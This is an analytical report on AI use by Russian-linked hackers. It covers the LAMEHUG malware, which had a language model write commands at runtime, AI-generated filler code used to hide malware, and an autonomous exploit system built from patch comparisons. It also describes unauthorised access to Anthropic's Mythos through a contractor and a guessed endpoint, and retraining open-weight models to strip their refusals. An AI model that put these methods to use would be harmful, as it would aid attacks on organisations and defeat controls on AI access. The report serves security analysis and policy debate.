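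## What public evidence shows Russian hackers using AI?

The firmest public evidence that Russian state hackers have used AI comes from Ukraine. On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government team that responds to cyberattacks, identified a phishing campaign against executive authorities, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The e-mails carried a program that asked an AI model for instructions as it ran. The requests were written into the program, so anyone who took it apart could read them.

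### LAMEHUG and APT28

CERT-UA named the program LAMEHUG. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian state service that runs CERT-UA, describes the attack. The hackers posed as a ministry representative, wrote from an e-mail account they had taken over, and attached a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF. The program inside collected basic details about the victim's computer, such as its hardware, running processes and network connections. It then searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for Office files, text files and PDFs, and sent copies to the hackers.

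Malware has done all of this for decades, but programmers normally write the commands into it. LAMEHUG instead contained plain-English descriptions of the task, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code-writing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One description was a request for commands to create a folder, gather information about the computer and its network, and save the results in a text file. Another was a request for commands to copy the user's documents into that folder. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the program ran whatever the model sent back without checking it. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had found it in June. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

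Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The hackers used a copy on Hugging Face, and Google thinks they probably got in with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face can cancel a token, but a group that has downloaded the model can still run it on a powerful enough computer.

CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with "moderate confidence". Google attributed it without that reservation to APT28, which it called a Russian government-backed actor. APT28 is the GRU group in the joint advisory that the MIVD had co-signed two months earlier. No other public case links the use of AI in an attack so closely to a Russian intelligence service.

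The case does not show that AI made the attack faster. The descriptions in the program were fixed, so a programmer could have written the matching Windows commands once, in a few minutes, and put them in the file. Asking a model adds a short delay on every infected computer, and the program fails if a firewall blocks the connection or the token stops working. The hackers may have accepted these drawbacks because a scanner that searches files for known malicious commands would not find any, and because the model can word its answer differently each time. Or they may have been testing the technique on a real target.

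Google saw later versions of the program that hid their code better and communicated with the hackers in a different way, so APT28 apparently thought it worth improving. Google nevertheless called this kind of malware "nascent" and classed two of the five AI-enabled malware families on its list as experimental. CERT-UA did not say in its notice how many officials had opened the attachment or what the hackers had obtained.

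### What AI companies see of their Russian users

A company that runs an AI model can read what its users ask, so it can catch hackers earlier than their victims can. In November 2025 Google named North Korea, Iran and China in its key findings as states whose hackers misused its Gemini models. It did not list Russia there, although the same publication described APT28's use of Qwen. A company's records cover only its own models, so Russia's absence from that list was weak evidence that Russian hackers were not using AI.

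State hackers have good reason to avoid an American company's model. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google used this to disrupt the group's campaign. A more careful group would run an open-weight model on its own computers or get access under someone else's name. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google found Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces selling access to AI models through stolen accounts, at prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). The AI company then sees a hacked business's account and may never learn who used it.

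In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added Russia to the states whose hackers had put AI to practical use in late 2025. It describes one case from the AI request through to the attack. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for e-mail addresses and login details, and shortly afterwards targeted all these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Such targets would interest a Russian service, but Google did not attribute the group to any country.

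Google wrote that AI lets hackers move from research to attack faster and on a broader scale. It gave no times or numbers for UNC6418 or for a similar group working without AI, and the MIVD's similar claim two months later also lacked such a comparison. Google also said it had not yet seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has firmer evidence about Russia. Hackers linked to Russia had attacked Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in which a language model had written part of the code. That part is filler that makes the program look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is on daylight saving time.

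Google recognised the filler in CANFAIL from comments in the code that described certain blocks as unused. Programmers write comments to explain their work to colleagues, and models add them routinely. Google concluded that the hackers had probably asked the model for large amounts of inactive code and left its explanations in place. Similar traces revealed that a group of criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day. Their script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up. This method catches careless hackers, but those who delete the comments leave much less evidence, so public cases probably understate how many hackers write code with AI and make them look clumsier than they are.

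Google has described the group behind CANFAIL as possibly affiliated with Russian intelligence, and as less skilled and less well resourced than other Russian groups. Google also thought the group had begun to overcome some of its technical limits by using language models. If so, AI is helping a weaker group do what stronger ones could already do. The MIVD says the number of Russian hackers able to cause trouble is rising, and AI could add to that number even if it made none of them faster. The filler is used for concealment, which might let more attacks succeed, but Google has not published a success rate with or without it.

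Google saw more ambitious use of AI by other states, and singled out Chinese and North Korean groups for their interest in using it to find software flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test programs that exploit them. Google judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. It has not published evidence of similar scale for a Russian state group. Anthropic's 2026 cases included one suspected Russian state group, but no comparison with unaided hackers.

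Google also found suspected voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian influence campaign. Its operators appear to have taken genuine videos and added fake audio that imitated real journalists. The purpose was to spread false messages, not to break into computer systems.

### Russian-speaking hackers without a known link to the state

The clearest evidence of large-scale use concerns criminals. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor had used AI to break into hundreds of firewalls. Breaking into that many requires a method that works repeatedly with little effort per target, and AI is well suited to helping with that.

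Amazon's case does not show that the Russian state directed the attacks. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and a hacker seeking money does not need instructions from an intelligence service. To show state direction, investigators would need evidence such as orders, payments, servers shared with a known state group, or victims worth targeting only for espionage. A criminal working for himself falls outside the MIVD's category of Russian cyber actors.

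Criminal break-ins can still be useful to the state, since groups such as LAUNDRY BEAR buy stolen login data. If AI lets criminals gain more access, Russian services will have more to buy, even if they never use AI themselves. Nobody has shown that this happened with the firewalls.

A more advanced case became public on 16 November 2026, when Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that finds software flaws and exploits them without human help (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, connects several AI agents, some using leading companies' models and some using models on the hackers' own machines. It constantly compares the code of widely used web software before and after each update. From the changes, it works out which flaw the update repairs, writes a program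 to exploit that flaw and runs it against websites that may not have installed the update yet.

Only two months earlier, Google had written that it had not yet seen hackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The discovery therefore went beyond what Google had previously seen from criminals or spies.

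The evidence of a link with Russia is weak. Google relied on Russian-language comments in the code, including one in a settings file that told the user to enter access keys there and not in a chat. Google named no group or state. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that such comments do not reliably show where the operator comes from. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it or both, so whoever wrote the comments may not have launched the attacks. The targets were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. A Russian service might be interested in a French broadcaster, but a criminal looking for outdated software could have chosen the same websites.

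The damage is also uncertain. Google found the system on a server that the hackers had left open to the internet, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. Some of these scripts explored internal networks or guessed passwords, and one removed the hidden access that rival hackers had left on a website. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the hackers had automated the process all the way to unauthorised access to organisations. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the hackers had stolen the data using an exploit the system had written.

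### Other figures on speed

Several figures that Google published in 2026 do not measure Russian hacking, though they are easy to read that way. In the second quarter, a hacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login data in less than six hours. The agents looked for weaknesses, solved problems as they arose and changed internet addresses on their own, and the hacker obtained thousands of passwords and keys. Google did not tie the case to Russia and, according to Help Net Security, believes the hacker was probably after money.

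In August, hackers attacked hundreds of organisations that used print servers from the Australian company PaperCut. They began four days after two flaws in the software became known and probably used language models, according to IT-Administrator. That campaign also has no published link to Russia.

The number of zero-days in use rose as well. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. exploit_agent does not explain any of that increase, because it starts from flaws that the software maker has already fixed. The increase could mean that AI is helping hackers find flaws, but one high month is weak evidence of that.

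### Attacks on EU bodies and on Ukraine's supporters

If AI had made Russian state hackers much faster or more effective by 2025, the organisations they attack most should have noticed. Russia accounted for 32% of the malicious activity that CERT-EU could link to a country in 2025, just behind China at 37%. CERT-EU found that Russia-linked hackers behaved much as in earlier years, concentrating first on Ukraine and then on organisations in EU countries that supported it.

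CERT-EU saw hackers use AI more that year, for phishing messages, cloned voices, deepfakes of officials and malicious scripts. Both espionage cases in its passage on AI involved groups linked to China. Its examples of Russian activity involve older methods. APT28 collected passwords and exploited internet-connected cameras, and in a September campaign it relied on tools already built into Windows. The same group had used LAMEHUG in Ukraine a few months earlier, which suggests that it did not need a language model for most of its work.

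The number of significant incidents at EU bodies fell from 15 in 2024 to nine in 2025. CERT-EU does not know why and warns against taking the drop as a sign of a smaller threat or better defence. With so few incidents, the drop could be due to a single group being less active that year. Still, these bodies did not suffer a wave of serious break-ins as hackers took up AI. In seven of the nine cases, the intruders got in through a software flaw, which is where a system like exploit_agent would help them most.

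The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania and its partners reached a similar conclusion for a region that includes Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine. They recorded 5,418 incidents in 2025. The centre's *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* says that criminals used AI, though less than its analysts had predicted. AI made it "easier and quicker" to get into systems and take data out, but did not produce new types of attack. AI-written messages were still fairly easy to recognise at the start of the year, because of mistakes and unnatural phrasing, but much harder by the end. That supports the press's claim about convincing phishing messages, although it applies to hackers in general.

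DDoS attacks made up 44.4% of the incidents, and pro-Russian groups such as NoName057(16) carried out many of them. The Lithuanian analysts found that these groups often attacked within a day or two of a country announcing aid to Ukraine, and that NoName057(16) and its allies could switch from one country to another in less than a day. Moving this fast does not require AI, because the group keeps a list of targets for its supporters' computers to attack and only has to change the list.

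The speed of Russian hackers can easily be mistaken for a sign of AI. In May 2025 Google exposed malware called LOSTKEYS, which belonged to COLDRIVER, a Russian state-sponsored group that spies on policy advisers, dissidents and staff of non-governmental organisations. The Hacker News' *Google Identifies Three New Russian Malware Families Created by COLDRIVER Hackers* (2025) reports that the group was using new malware within five days. Google's researchers think the hackers rushed out a simple program as a stopgap and then replaced it with a more flexible one. The exposure gave them reason to hurry, and they may have had some of the code ready. Google does not know how long the new malware had been in development.

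### How far the evidence goes

Some cases are tied to the Russian state more firmly than others, and the labels for these ties are easy to confuse. Calling hackers "government-backed" is a claim that a government supports them. "Russia-nexus", Google's term for the hackers who used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, means only that they have some link with Russia. "Russian-speaking" refers only to the language the hackers speak.

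| Case | Tie to the Russian state | Use of AI | Faster or broader attacks | Greater harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Strong: APT28 | Certain, since the requests are in the program | Not shown | Not shown |
| UNC6418, late 2025 | None established; targets in Ukraine and the defence sector | Seen by Google in its own records | Plausible, not measured | Not shown |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, reported in 2026 | Some link to Russia; possibly its intelligence services for CANFAIL | Inferred from the code | Not shown | Not shown |
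| Firewalls, reported in February 2026 | None established; Russian-speaking criminal | Reported by Amazon | Broader: hundreds of devices | Many break-ins, further damage unclear |
| exploit_agent, reported in November 2026 | None established; comments in Russian | Certain, since the system was on the server | Automated, but number of victims unknown | Stolen data, but the means of theft not established |

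There is good evidence that Russian hackers use AI. APT28 used it against Ukrainian officials in the year the MIVD's report covers, and Google found signs of it in other malware that Russia-linked hackers used in Ukraine. It would now be more surprising if a Russian intelligence service did not use AI at all than if it did.

There is good evidence that Russian-speaking criminals use AI to make attacks faster or broader, but poor evidence that the Russian state does. In the cases with the strongest ties to Russia, LAMEHUG and CANFAIL, AI wrote commands or filler. The most automated cases have no established tie to the state. No published case shows Russian spies running automated attacks on hundreds of targets, though the cases taken together can give that impression. The MIVD's wording is more modest, and it fits a group that has a model write commands while its malware is running.

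The claim that AI has made Russian attacks more harmful has the least public evidence. To support it, someone would have to find an attack that succeeded, or did more damage, because the hackers had AI. Hackers could have carried out the LAMEHUG thefts with ordinary commands, and nobody has published how much exploit_agent stole by its own means. CERT-EU's figures do not support the claim either, because they cover all hackers and CERT-EU cannot explain the change in them.

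The cases become more serious over time, though. In July 2025 Russian hackers had a model write a few commands. By November 2026 someone who wrote in Russian had a system that could find a flaw and exploit it on its own. Part of the difference is that the first case involved a spy agency and the second may have involved a criminal gang. But the models had also become much more capable, and Russia's intelligence services can get the same ones.

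### Old methods in greater volume

The hackers in these cases used almost entirely familiar methods. They sent phishing e-mails, copied documents, guessed passwords and exploited flaws that already had a fix. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers do not necessarily use entirely new methods, but exploit known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale.

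AI also produces many exploits that fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Automated attacks are also easier to notice because they create conspicuous network traffic and leave recognisable traces in code.

Vanderlee told Information Age that the wider reach of hackers' campaigns would probably make up for any drop in the success rate. In a hypothetical example, a group that attacks 50 organisations by hand and gets into 10% of them has five victims. If AI lets it attack 1,000 with the same methods and only 2% of those attempts succeed, it has 20. Failed attempts also create work for defenders, who have to check whether each new exploit works and whether each alarm matters.

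This argument is stronger for criminals, who seldom care which company pays them, than for spies, who want access to particular organisations and can lose it through one easily detected attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets, while AI mainly lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups once needed a specialist to do.

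But targets never see much of the work involved in espionage. UNC6418 used Gemini to collect addresses before it sent any messages, and an intelligence service could sort stolen mail with an open-weight model on its own computers. Neither task creates traffic on the victim's network. Russian spies could therefore use AI to prepare more attacks and read more of what they steal without becoming easier to detect, and outsiders would have little chance of measuring the increase.

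## What does Anthropic's Mythos model have to do with the warning?

The MIVD did not warn about Mythos. Its 48-page annual report covers 2025 and does not mention Mythos, Anthropic or any other AI model or developer. Politico's journalists added Mythos as background because it was in the news when the report came out. In Adevărul's version of their article, the only connection between Mythos and the warning is a remark that the warning came at an especially tense moment for the cybersecurity community.

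Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, about two weeks before the MIVD published its report. The report includes some material from 2026, such as a link to the MIVD's 9 March advisory on Signal and WhatsApp, so the year on its cover does not rule out a reference to Mythos. But the text was probably close to final by early April. The MIVD was also describing what Russian hackers could already do, and Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos at the time. In the best-documented case of Russian state hackers using AI in 2025, APT28 relied on Qwen, a far less capable model that anyone could download.

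In December 2024, sixteen months before Mythos, the Dutch services AIVD, MIVD and NCTV (2024) had already judged in a joint publication that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. They were concerned that hostile actors could more easily, quickly, cheaply and convincingly do what used to take more technical knowledge, time and money. They did not regard the technology as a danger in itself.

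Some retellings treated the concern about Mythos as part of the MIVD's warning. The OECD's AI-generated summary mentions Mythos in the middle of its account of what the MIVD said and doesn't mention the experts to whom Politico attributed the concern. iPress.ua wrongly attributed the saving of hours to the MIVD, but it presented Mythos as a separate worry among experts.

### What Anthropic announced

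Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. According to *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from the American technology site Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of critical flaws across all the major browsers and operating systems. Anthropic released a document of more than 200 pages with the announcement, and Tom's Hardware thought it contained a good deal of marketing.

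Mozilla provided some outside confirmation when it announced that it had used Mythos to find and repair more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own total, because Mozilla's programmers had to understand each flaw to fix it. The number does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or how many Mozilla would have found without Mythos.

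Anthropic did not release the model to the public. To prevent misuse, it gave access to a limited number of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. Apple and Goldman Sachs were among the first testers, according to *Anthropic priznao* on the Croatian news site tportal. Some non-profits also took part, and Anthropic did not name all the participants.

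A few days before the reports of unauthorised access, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company that had suddenly realised its product could be very good, but very bad in the wrong hands.

### How outsiders got in

Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. The members met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they looked for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's services.

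Besides that access, the group needed to know where to find Mythos, which Anthropic considered too risky to publish. Tom's Hardware writes that its members guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They knew the naming pattern from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The hackers who stole that data had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised.

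The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is fairly good evidence that it had access. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it was investigating reports of possible unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had found no sign of any effect on its own systems. According to tportal's headline, Anthropic admitted that someone broke into Mythos, but in the article the company confirms only that it is investigating.

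As far as is known, the group did not use Mythos for hacking. It gave the model simple tasks such as building websites, and Bloomberg's source said that the members wanted to experiment. According to Tom's Hardware, they also held back because requests about cybersecurity might have led Anthropic to notice them and cut them off. Outsiders have to take the group's word for much of this. None of these accounts connects the group with Russia.

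They also don't describe anyone copying the model. The group was using Mythos on computers that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out. Someone who stole the model's files could keep using them indefinitely.

### What the Dutch government told parliament

On 24 April two members of the Tweede Kamer, El Boujdaini and Kathmann, put twelve questions to the government about an NRC newspaper article on the incident. They wanted a reply before a parliamentary round table on cybersecurity on 20 May. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026) dates the article to 12 April in a footnote, but the article's web address contains the date 22 April, which fits the other coverage.

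The justice minister, Van Weel, and the state secretary for the digital economy, Aerdts (spelled "Aerts" in the letter), replied on 1 June. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*, Van Weel and Aerts (2026) confirmed only one thing about the incident, that they knew of the NRC article. They did not say whether the access had taken place or whether it had affected anyone in the Netherlands. When the MPs asked whether the government had enough insight into leaks and thefts of advanced models, they listed the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers and regulators but did not answer yes or no. They thought it too early to require AI companies to disclose more about their security and incidents, because the existing rules had only recently taken effect.

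They mainly argued that the danger did not come from one particular model. They said that freely available models were getting closer to the most advanced ones, and that a model's abilities come largely from the "harness" around it, the software that gives a model tools, passes it information and lets it work through a task in steps. As evidence, they cited leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

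The point about the harness is weakly supported, because the source code can show what the harness does but not how much it would achieve with a worse model.

El Boujdaini and Kathmann also asked whether governments should have access to Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Van Weel and Aerts advised restraint. They said independent research, which they did not name, shows that defenders often do not need the most advanced models to find vulnerabilities. They also said relying on Mythos would make the Netherlands more dependent on a foreign company that sets the terms of access. They thought the government could use AI for this work safely if it did not tie itself to a single supplier.

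Four weeks later, the defence minister officially linked these answers to the MIVD's warning. Members of the CDA party had asked her about the warning's passage on AI, and in the exchange published by the Tweede Kamer she referred them to the Mythos answers for the effects on society and economic security. Part of her reply repeats the earlier text almost word for word. But Van Weel and Aerdts had written about AI policy without mentioning Russia or the MIVD, so their answers contain nothing about how Russian hackers use AI.

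### The argument that leads from Mythos to Russia

The experts in Politico's article feared that Mythos, once widely available, could give malicious actors an unprecedented ability to break into critical systems. This concern applies to Russia only if such models greatly help attackers, Russian hackers obtain one or something equally good, and defenders have not repaired enough of their software by then.

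Finding flaws is only one part of an attack, so the number a model finds does not show whether it could manage the rest. tportal reports that British experts quoted by the Guardian thought Mythos could carry out multi-step attacks and find weaknesses without human help. The same tasks would usually take people days. The experts' assessment does not cover how often the model would succeed against an organisation that notices an intruder and shuts it out.

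Van Weel and Aerts accepted the first claim in general terms, without giving figures. They wrote that advanced models can find flaws much faster and on a larger scale than was possible before, which could greatly shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

Sceptics have pointed out that older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos. Tom's Hardware accepts this but adds that they are slower and possibly less thorough. The Dutch ministers also thought the gap between the best models and the rest might be smaller than the publicity suggested. That may be true for finding flaws in a piece of code, but small differences compound in a complete attack, where a model has to combine many steps. In a hypothetical ten-step attack where every step must succeed, a model that manages each step 95% of the time would complete the attack about 60% of the time, compared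 with about 11% for a model that manages each step 80% of the time.

It is less clear how much of this ability Russian hackers would use. In the operations that the Dutch services have described in detail, Russian hackers mostly bought stolen login data or deceived people. Those who took over Signal accounts did not need a flaw in Signal. A model like Mythos would help Russian groups most with using unknown flaws and quickly exploiting published ones, methods that the MIVD's annual report associates specifically with Chinese hackers. Such a model might still change what Russian groups do, since a group that now relies on phishing could attack its targets' servers instead if finding a way in became easy.

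### Could Russian hackers get an equivalent?

A Russian service could try to secretly use an American company's model or steal the model's files, or it could wait for a similar model that anyone can download.

The Discord group showed that secret use is possible. Hobbyists reached Mythos on its first day with the help of one employee of a contractor, and an intelligence service that recruits people online for money could try the same. But the service would be using Mythos on someone else's computers, where the company could read its requests, learn its targets and methods, and close its access. Stealing the model's files would avoid this but would be much harder.

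Waiting for open models to catch up is easier, and the Dutch government thought they were doing so. It repeated this in August, when Aerdts (2026) answered later questions about Anthropic's models in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. Aerdts wrote that freely available models were coming close to the most advanced ones, but that it was uncertain what role they would play in the coming years. This supports the claim that open models are catching up more than any claim about when they will, because the reply doesn't estimate how many months behind they are.

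Safeguards are also harder to maintain in an open-weight model than in a company's own service. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave material about attacks out of its training data. But anyone who has the model's files can train it further to try to undo either measure, and the developer can't see this or cut off their access.

APT28 had already used an open-weight model in 2025, and a state can afford the powerful computers that a large model needs. Russian services will therefore probably obtain a model roughly as useful for hacking as Mythos Preview was in April, if they do not have one already, and they would not have to break into Anthropic to get it. But Anthropic had newer models by June, so a group that matched Mythos Preview would not necessarily have matched the best model.

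### Would defenders have repaired enough by then?

Even a short head start is enough for some products. Most copies of Firefox update automatically, so most users get Mozilla's fixes without having to do anything.

Many other systems are fixed only if someone installs the update, and Verizon's figures show how often that happens late or not at all. A longer head start does not help an organisation that never installs the update. The MIVD saw this problem in the Dutch government. After the attacks on Citrix NetScaler in the summer of 2025, it concluded from how government bodies handled the incidents that many central government organisations had inadequate security measures.

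Patches can even help attackers for a while, since systems such as exploit_agent work out the flaw from the patch. If defenders use models like Mythos to find and fix thousands of flaws, the patches they publish will also help attackers find those flaws, and every organisation that is slow to update will be easier to attack than before.

Aerdts expected organisations that automate their patching and monitoring to keep up, while those that patch or respond manually would become relatively more vulnerable. The claim that defenders will not be ready is therefore well founded for many organisations, but not all. A Russian service looking for information on arms deliveries can target the weakest company in the supply chain.

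### The case for restricted access, and its critics

The case for Anthropic's approach is that the people who can repair software should be the first to use such a model. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, Mozilla and attackers would have started looking for flaws in Firefox on the same day. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers could have given it to the model as easily as Mozilla did. By limiting access, Anthropic gave its partners time to find and fix flaws before everyone had the same tool.

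The unauthorised access weakens this argument but does not refute it. The limits on access were meant to delay misuse, and there is no public evidence that the Discord group misused the model. But Anthropic had presented the limits as a safeguard against far more dangerous people, and the group got past them on the first day through a contractor. Admitting more partners lets a company help repair more software, but it also means trusting more employees and suppliers.

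A second objection is that Anthropic chose which organisations got the head start. A large American bank could test Mythos, while a Dutch water company had to wait for others to find the flaws in the products it uses. The water company benefits from repairs to widely used software, but these don't help if its most important system is a specialised program that none of the partners examined.

European users discovered in June how little control they had over their access to Anthropic's models. On 12 June, after an American export control decision, Anthropic switched off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The Dutch government had received no warning. The MPs who raised the matter, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, described the shutdown as a measure against people without American citizenship, but Aerdts replied on 31 August that all users had lost access. By then, the restrictions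 had ended.

Aerdts expected little damage to Dutch business, because enough other good models were available, and repeated the view that defenders often do not need the most advanced models for cybersecurity. But Aerdts added that, in the longer term, companies without access to such models may become less able to find and repair flaws themselves, a point that was not in the answers of 1 June. The government was still reluctant to rely on a foreign supplier's model for this work and acknowledged that Europe had no comparable model of its own.

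The two positions are hard to reconcile. If the best models matter little for defence, losing them is a small problem, and so is their spread to attackers. If they matter a great deal, a government that avoids them gives up part of the head start that restricted access was supposed to provide. The government's remark about companies without access suggests that it expects the best models to matter more over time.

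The June episode also showed that access limits can affect defenders more than attackers. A Dutch company that had built its defences on Fable 5 lost them overnight because of a decision in Washington, while a Russian group running Qwen on its own computers would not have been affected.

### What the pairing got right and wrong

Politico was right that the spread of models like Mythos would matter more than what one company's partners could do with them in April. Within eight months, Russian-speaking hackers of unknown allegiance had automated the exploitation of newly patched flaws, partly using models that ran on their own machines.

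Articles that moved from Russian hackers using AI to a model that may outperform people at hacking may have left readers with a worse idea of what Russia was doing. Readers could conclude that Russia had such a model, or that the MIVD feared it would soon get one, but neither claim is in the annual report. The pairing also made one American product look like the source of the danger, as if Anthropic could resolve the MIVD's concern by withholding Mythos. The hackers the MIVD described were automating their attacks before Mythos existed and could have continued without it.

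## How far can the MIVD's judgement be relied on without its sources?

Public evidence shows that Russian military intelligence has used AI in an attack, but not that AI made its attacks faster. Readers have only the MIVD's word for the second point, so the warning's value depends on what the service could have known, how its earlier claims have held up, what it stands to gain and whether anyone else reached the same conclusion independently.

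### What the minister would not disclose

In June 2026, members of parliament sent the defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, written questions about the annual report. None asked what evidence supported the sentence on AI. PVV members did ask what assumptions lay behind another judgement, that Russia could be ready for a regional conflict with NATO within a year of the fighting in Ukraine ending, and why the MIVD thought one year was realistic.

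In the exchange that the Tweede Kamer published, the minister replied that she could not discuss the precise assumptions in public. She explained that the MIVD releases such judgements to raise public awareness and so make Dutch society more resilient, but that it must not release intelligence that could endanger national security. In her view, saying more about the sources would harm both security and resilience.

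The same reasoning could apply to the remark about AI. If the MIVD had learned about Russian use of AI by breaking into a hackers' server, describing what it found might show the hackers which server to abandon. But the minister could give the same answer to protect a weak judgement, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

She also would not say how many Dutch officials had fallen victim to the Signal and WhatsApp campaign, how many investigations into Chinese espionage were under way, or whether foreign powers were approaching defence staff more often. She normally withholds such details, so readers can infer little about the strength of the evidence on AI from her silence.

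Members of the CDA party raised AI, but they assumed that it made attacks both faster and more advanced, whereas the MIVD had linked it only to speed. The minister did not correct them. She said that AI can help attackers find flaws, write code, personalise phishing and process data, but gave no Russian example. She added that the defence organisation gathers intelligence on the AI capabilities of states with offensive cyber programmes. This makes it more likely that the MIVD based its sentence on something it had observed than on general reading about AI.

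The services publish technical details when these help defenders, as they did for LAUNDRY BEAR and the Signal campaign. They have not published such details about an AI-assisted Russian attack. Either the evidence is too sensitive to publish, or it does not concern a particular attack that others could learn to recognise.

### Reasons for trust

The MIVD may legally intercept traffic and break into hackers' own computers, where signs of AI use are easiest to find. Few other organisations could find out how a Russian group divides its work between people, ordinary software and AI. Whether the MIVD had such access to any Russian group in 2025 is secret.

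The MIVD also discards many of the reports it receives. In 2025 it registered 480 reports and signals of possible threats to the security or readiness of the armed forces, and after checking them it pursued only 51. The reports included suspicious situations around military sites and worries about extremists, so the figures do not show how strictly the service tests intelligence about hackers.

Outside oversight is a weaker reason for trust, because the CTIVD checks whether the service obeyed the law, not whether its conclusions are right.

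The MIVD's record on specific operations is good. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian officers over the attempt to hack the OPCW, and that October the MIVD showed photographs of the equipment in their rental car. On the same day, the US Department of Justice announced charges against seven GRU officers, including those four. The two governments had cooperated, but the American prosecutors had to persuade a grand jury. Microsoft had also worked with the Dutch services on LAUNDRY BEAR, but it could study the group's behaviour in its own cloud.

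Those claims were about who had carried out an operation, whereas the remark about AI concerns why Russian hackers are fast. That is harder to establish, even for a service that has identified the right hackers. The public record is also selective, because services tend to publicise the cases they are sure of.

The record on general trends is more mixed. In July 2025 the Dutch services forecast that Russian sabotage would keep increasing, but the MIVD later reported that it had already peaked a year before the forecast. The forecast was poor, but the MIVD did publish the later finding, which made the threat look smaller.

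The MIVD and the AIVD also reported findings that services determined to alarm the public could have left out. The MIVD called the number of cyberattacks during the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague strikingly low compared with earlier summits, and it admitted that it usually could not confirm Russian involvement in drone sightings. The AIVD wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the two services had found no acute successful Russian cyber sabotage in the Netherlands that year.

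### Reasons for caution

The passage on AI gives no figures, case or baseline, so "high pace" could describe a group that attacks ten organisations a month or one that attacks a thousand. This makes the claim hard to disprove, so the fact that nobody has yet disproved it is little evidence that it is accurate.

The lack of a baseline matters more because the service regularly reports a growing threat. In April 2025 its director, Reesink, had already said that the Russian threat to Europe was increasing, The Star reported. Without a baseline, a reader can't add up the yearly increases or check whether one year's rise was larger than the last.

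When an intelligence service reports that a threat has grown, sometimes only its knowledge of the threat has grown. In the main text of its 2025 report, the AIVD writes that the threat from countries with offensive cyber programmes is greater than it had previously estimated. The summary beside the text says that the threat is greater than before. If the AIVD had merely underestimated the threat, the main text would be right and the summary wrong. The MIVD's statement that Russian capabilities are growing raises the same doubt, because the MIVD may only have learned more about them.

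The MIVD also has an interest in being believed. In his foreword, Reesink writes that the service's temporary extra powers are not enough to keep up with threats, and that the intelligence act needs to be revised. The minister told parliament that the current law no longer gives the services the framework they need, and cited Russia and China. She used the OPCW case to support a plan to let the MIVD cooperate with many more government bodies. She also wrote that the defence organisation's intelligence branch had grown considerably in recent years and would probably continue to do so.

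There is little reason to conclude that the MIVD invented or inflated the remark about AI to get money or powers. Reesink did not use the remark in the foreword where he argued for the new law. According to the CTIVD, the governing parties had already agreed in January 2026 to speed up the revision, so by April the service had less need to persuade them.

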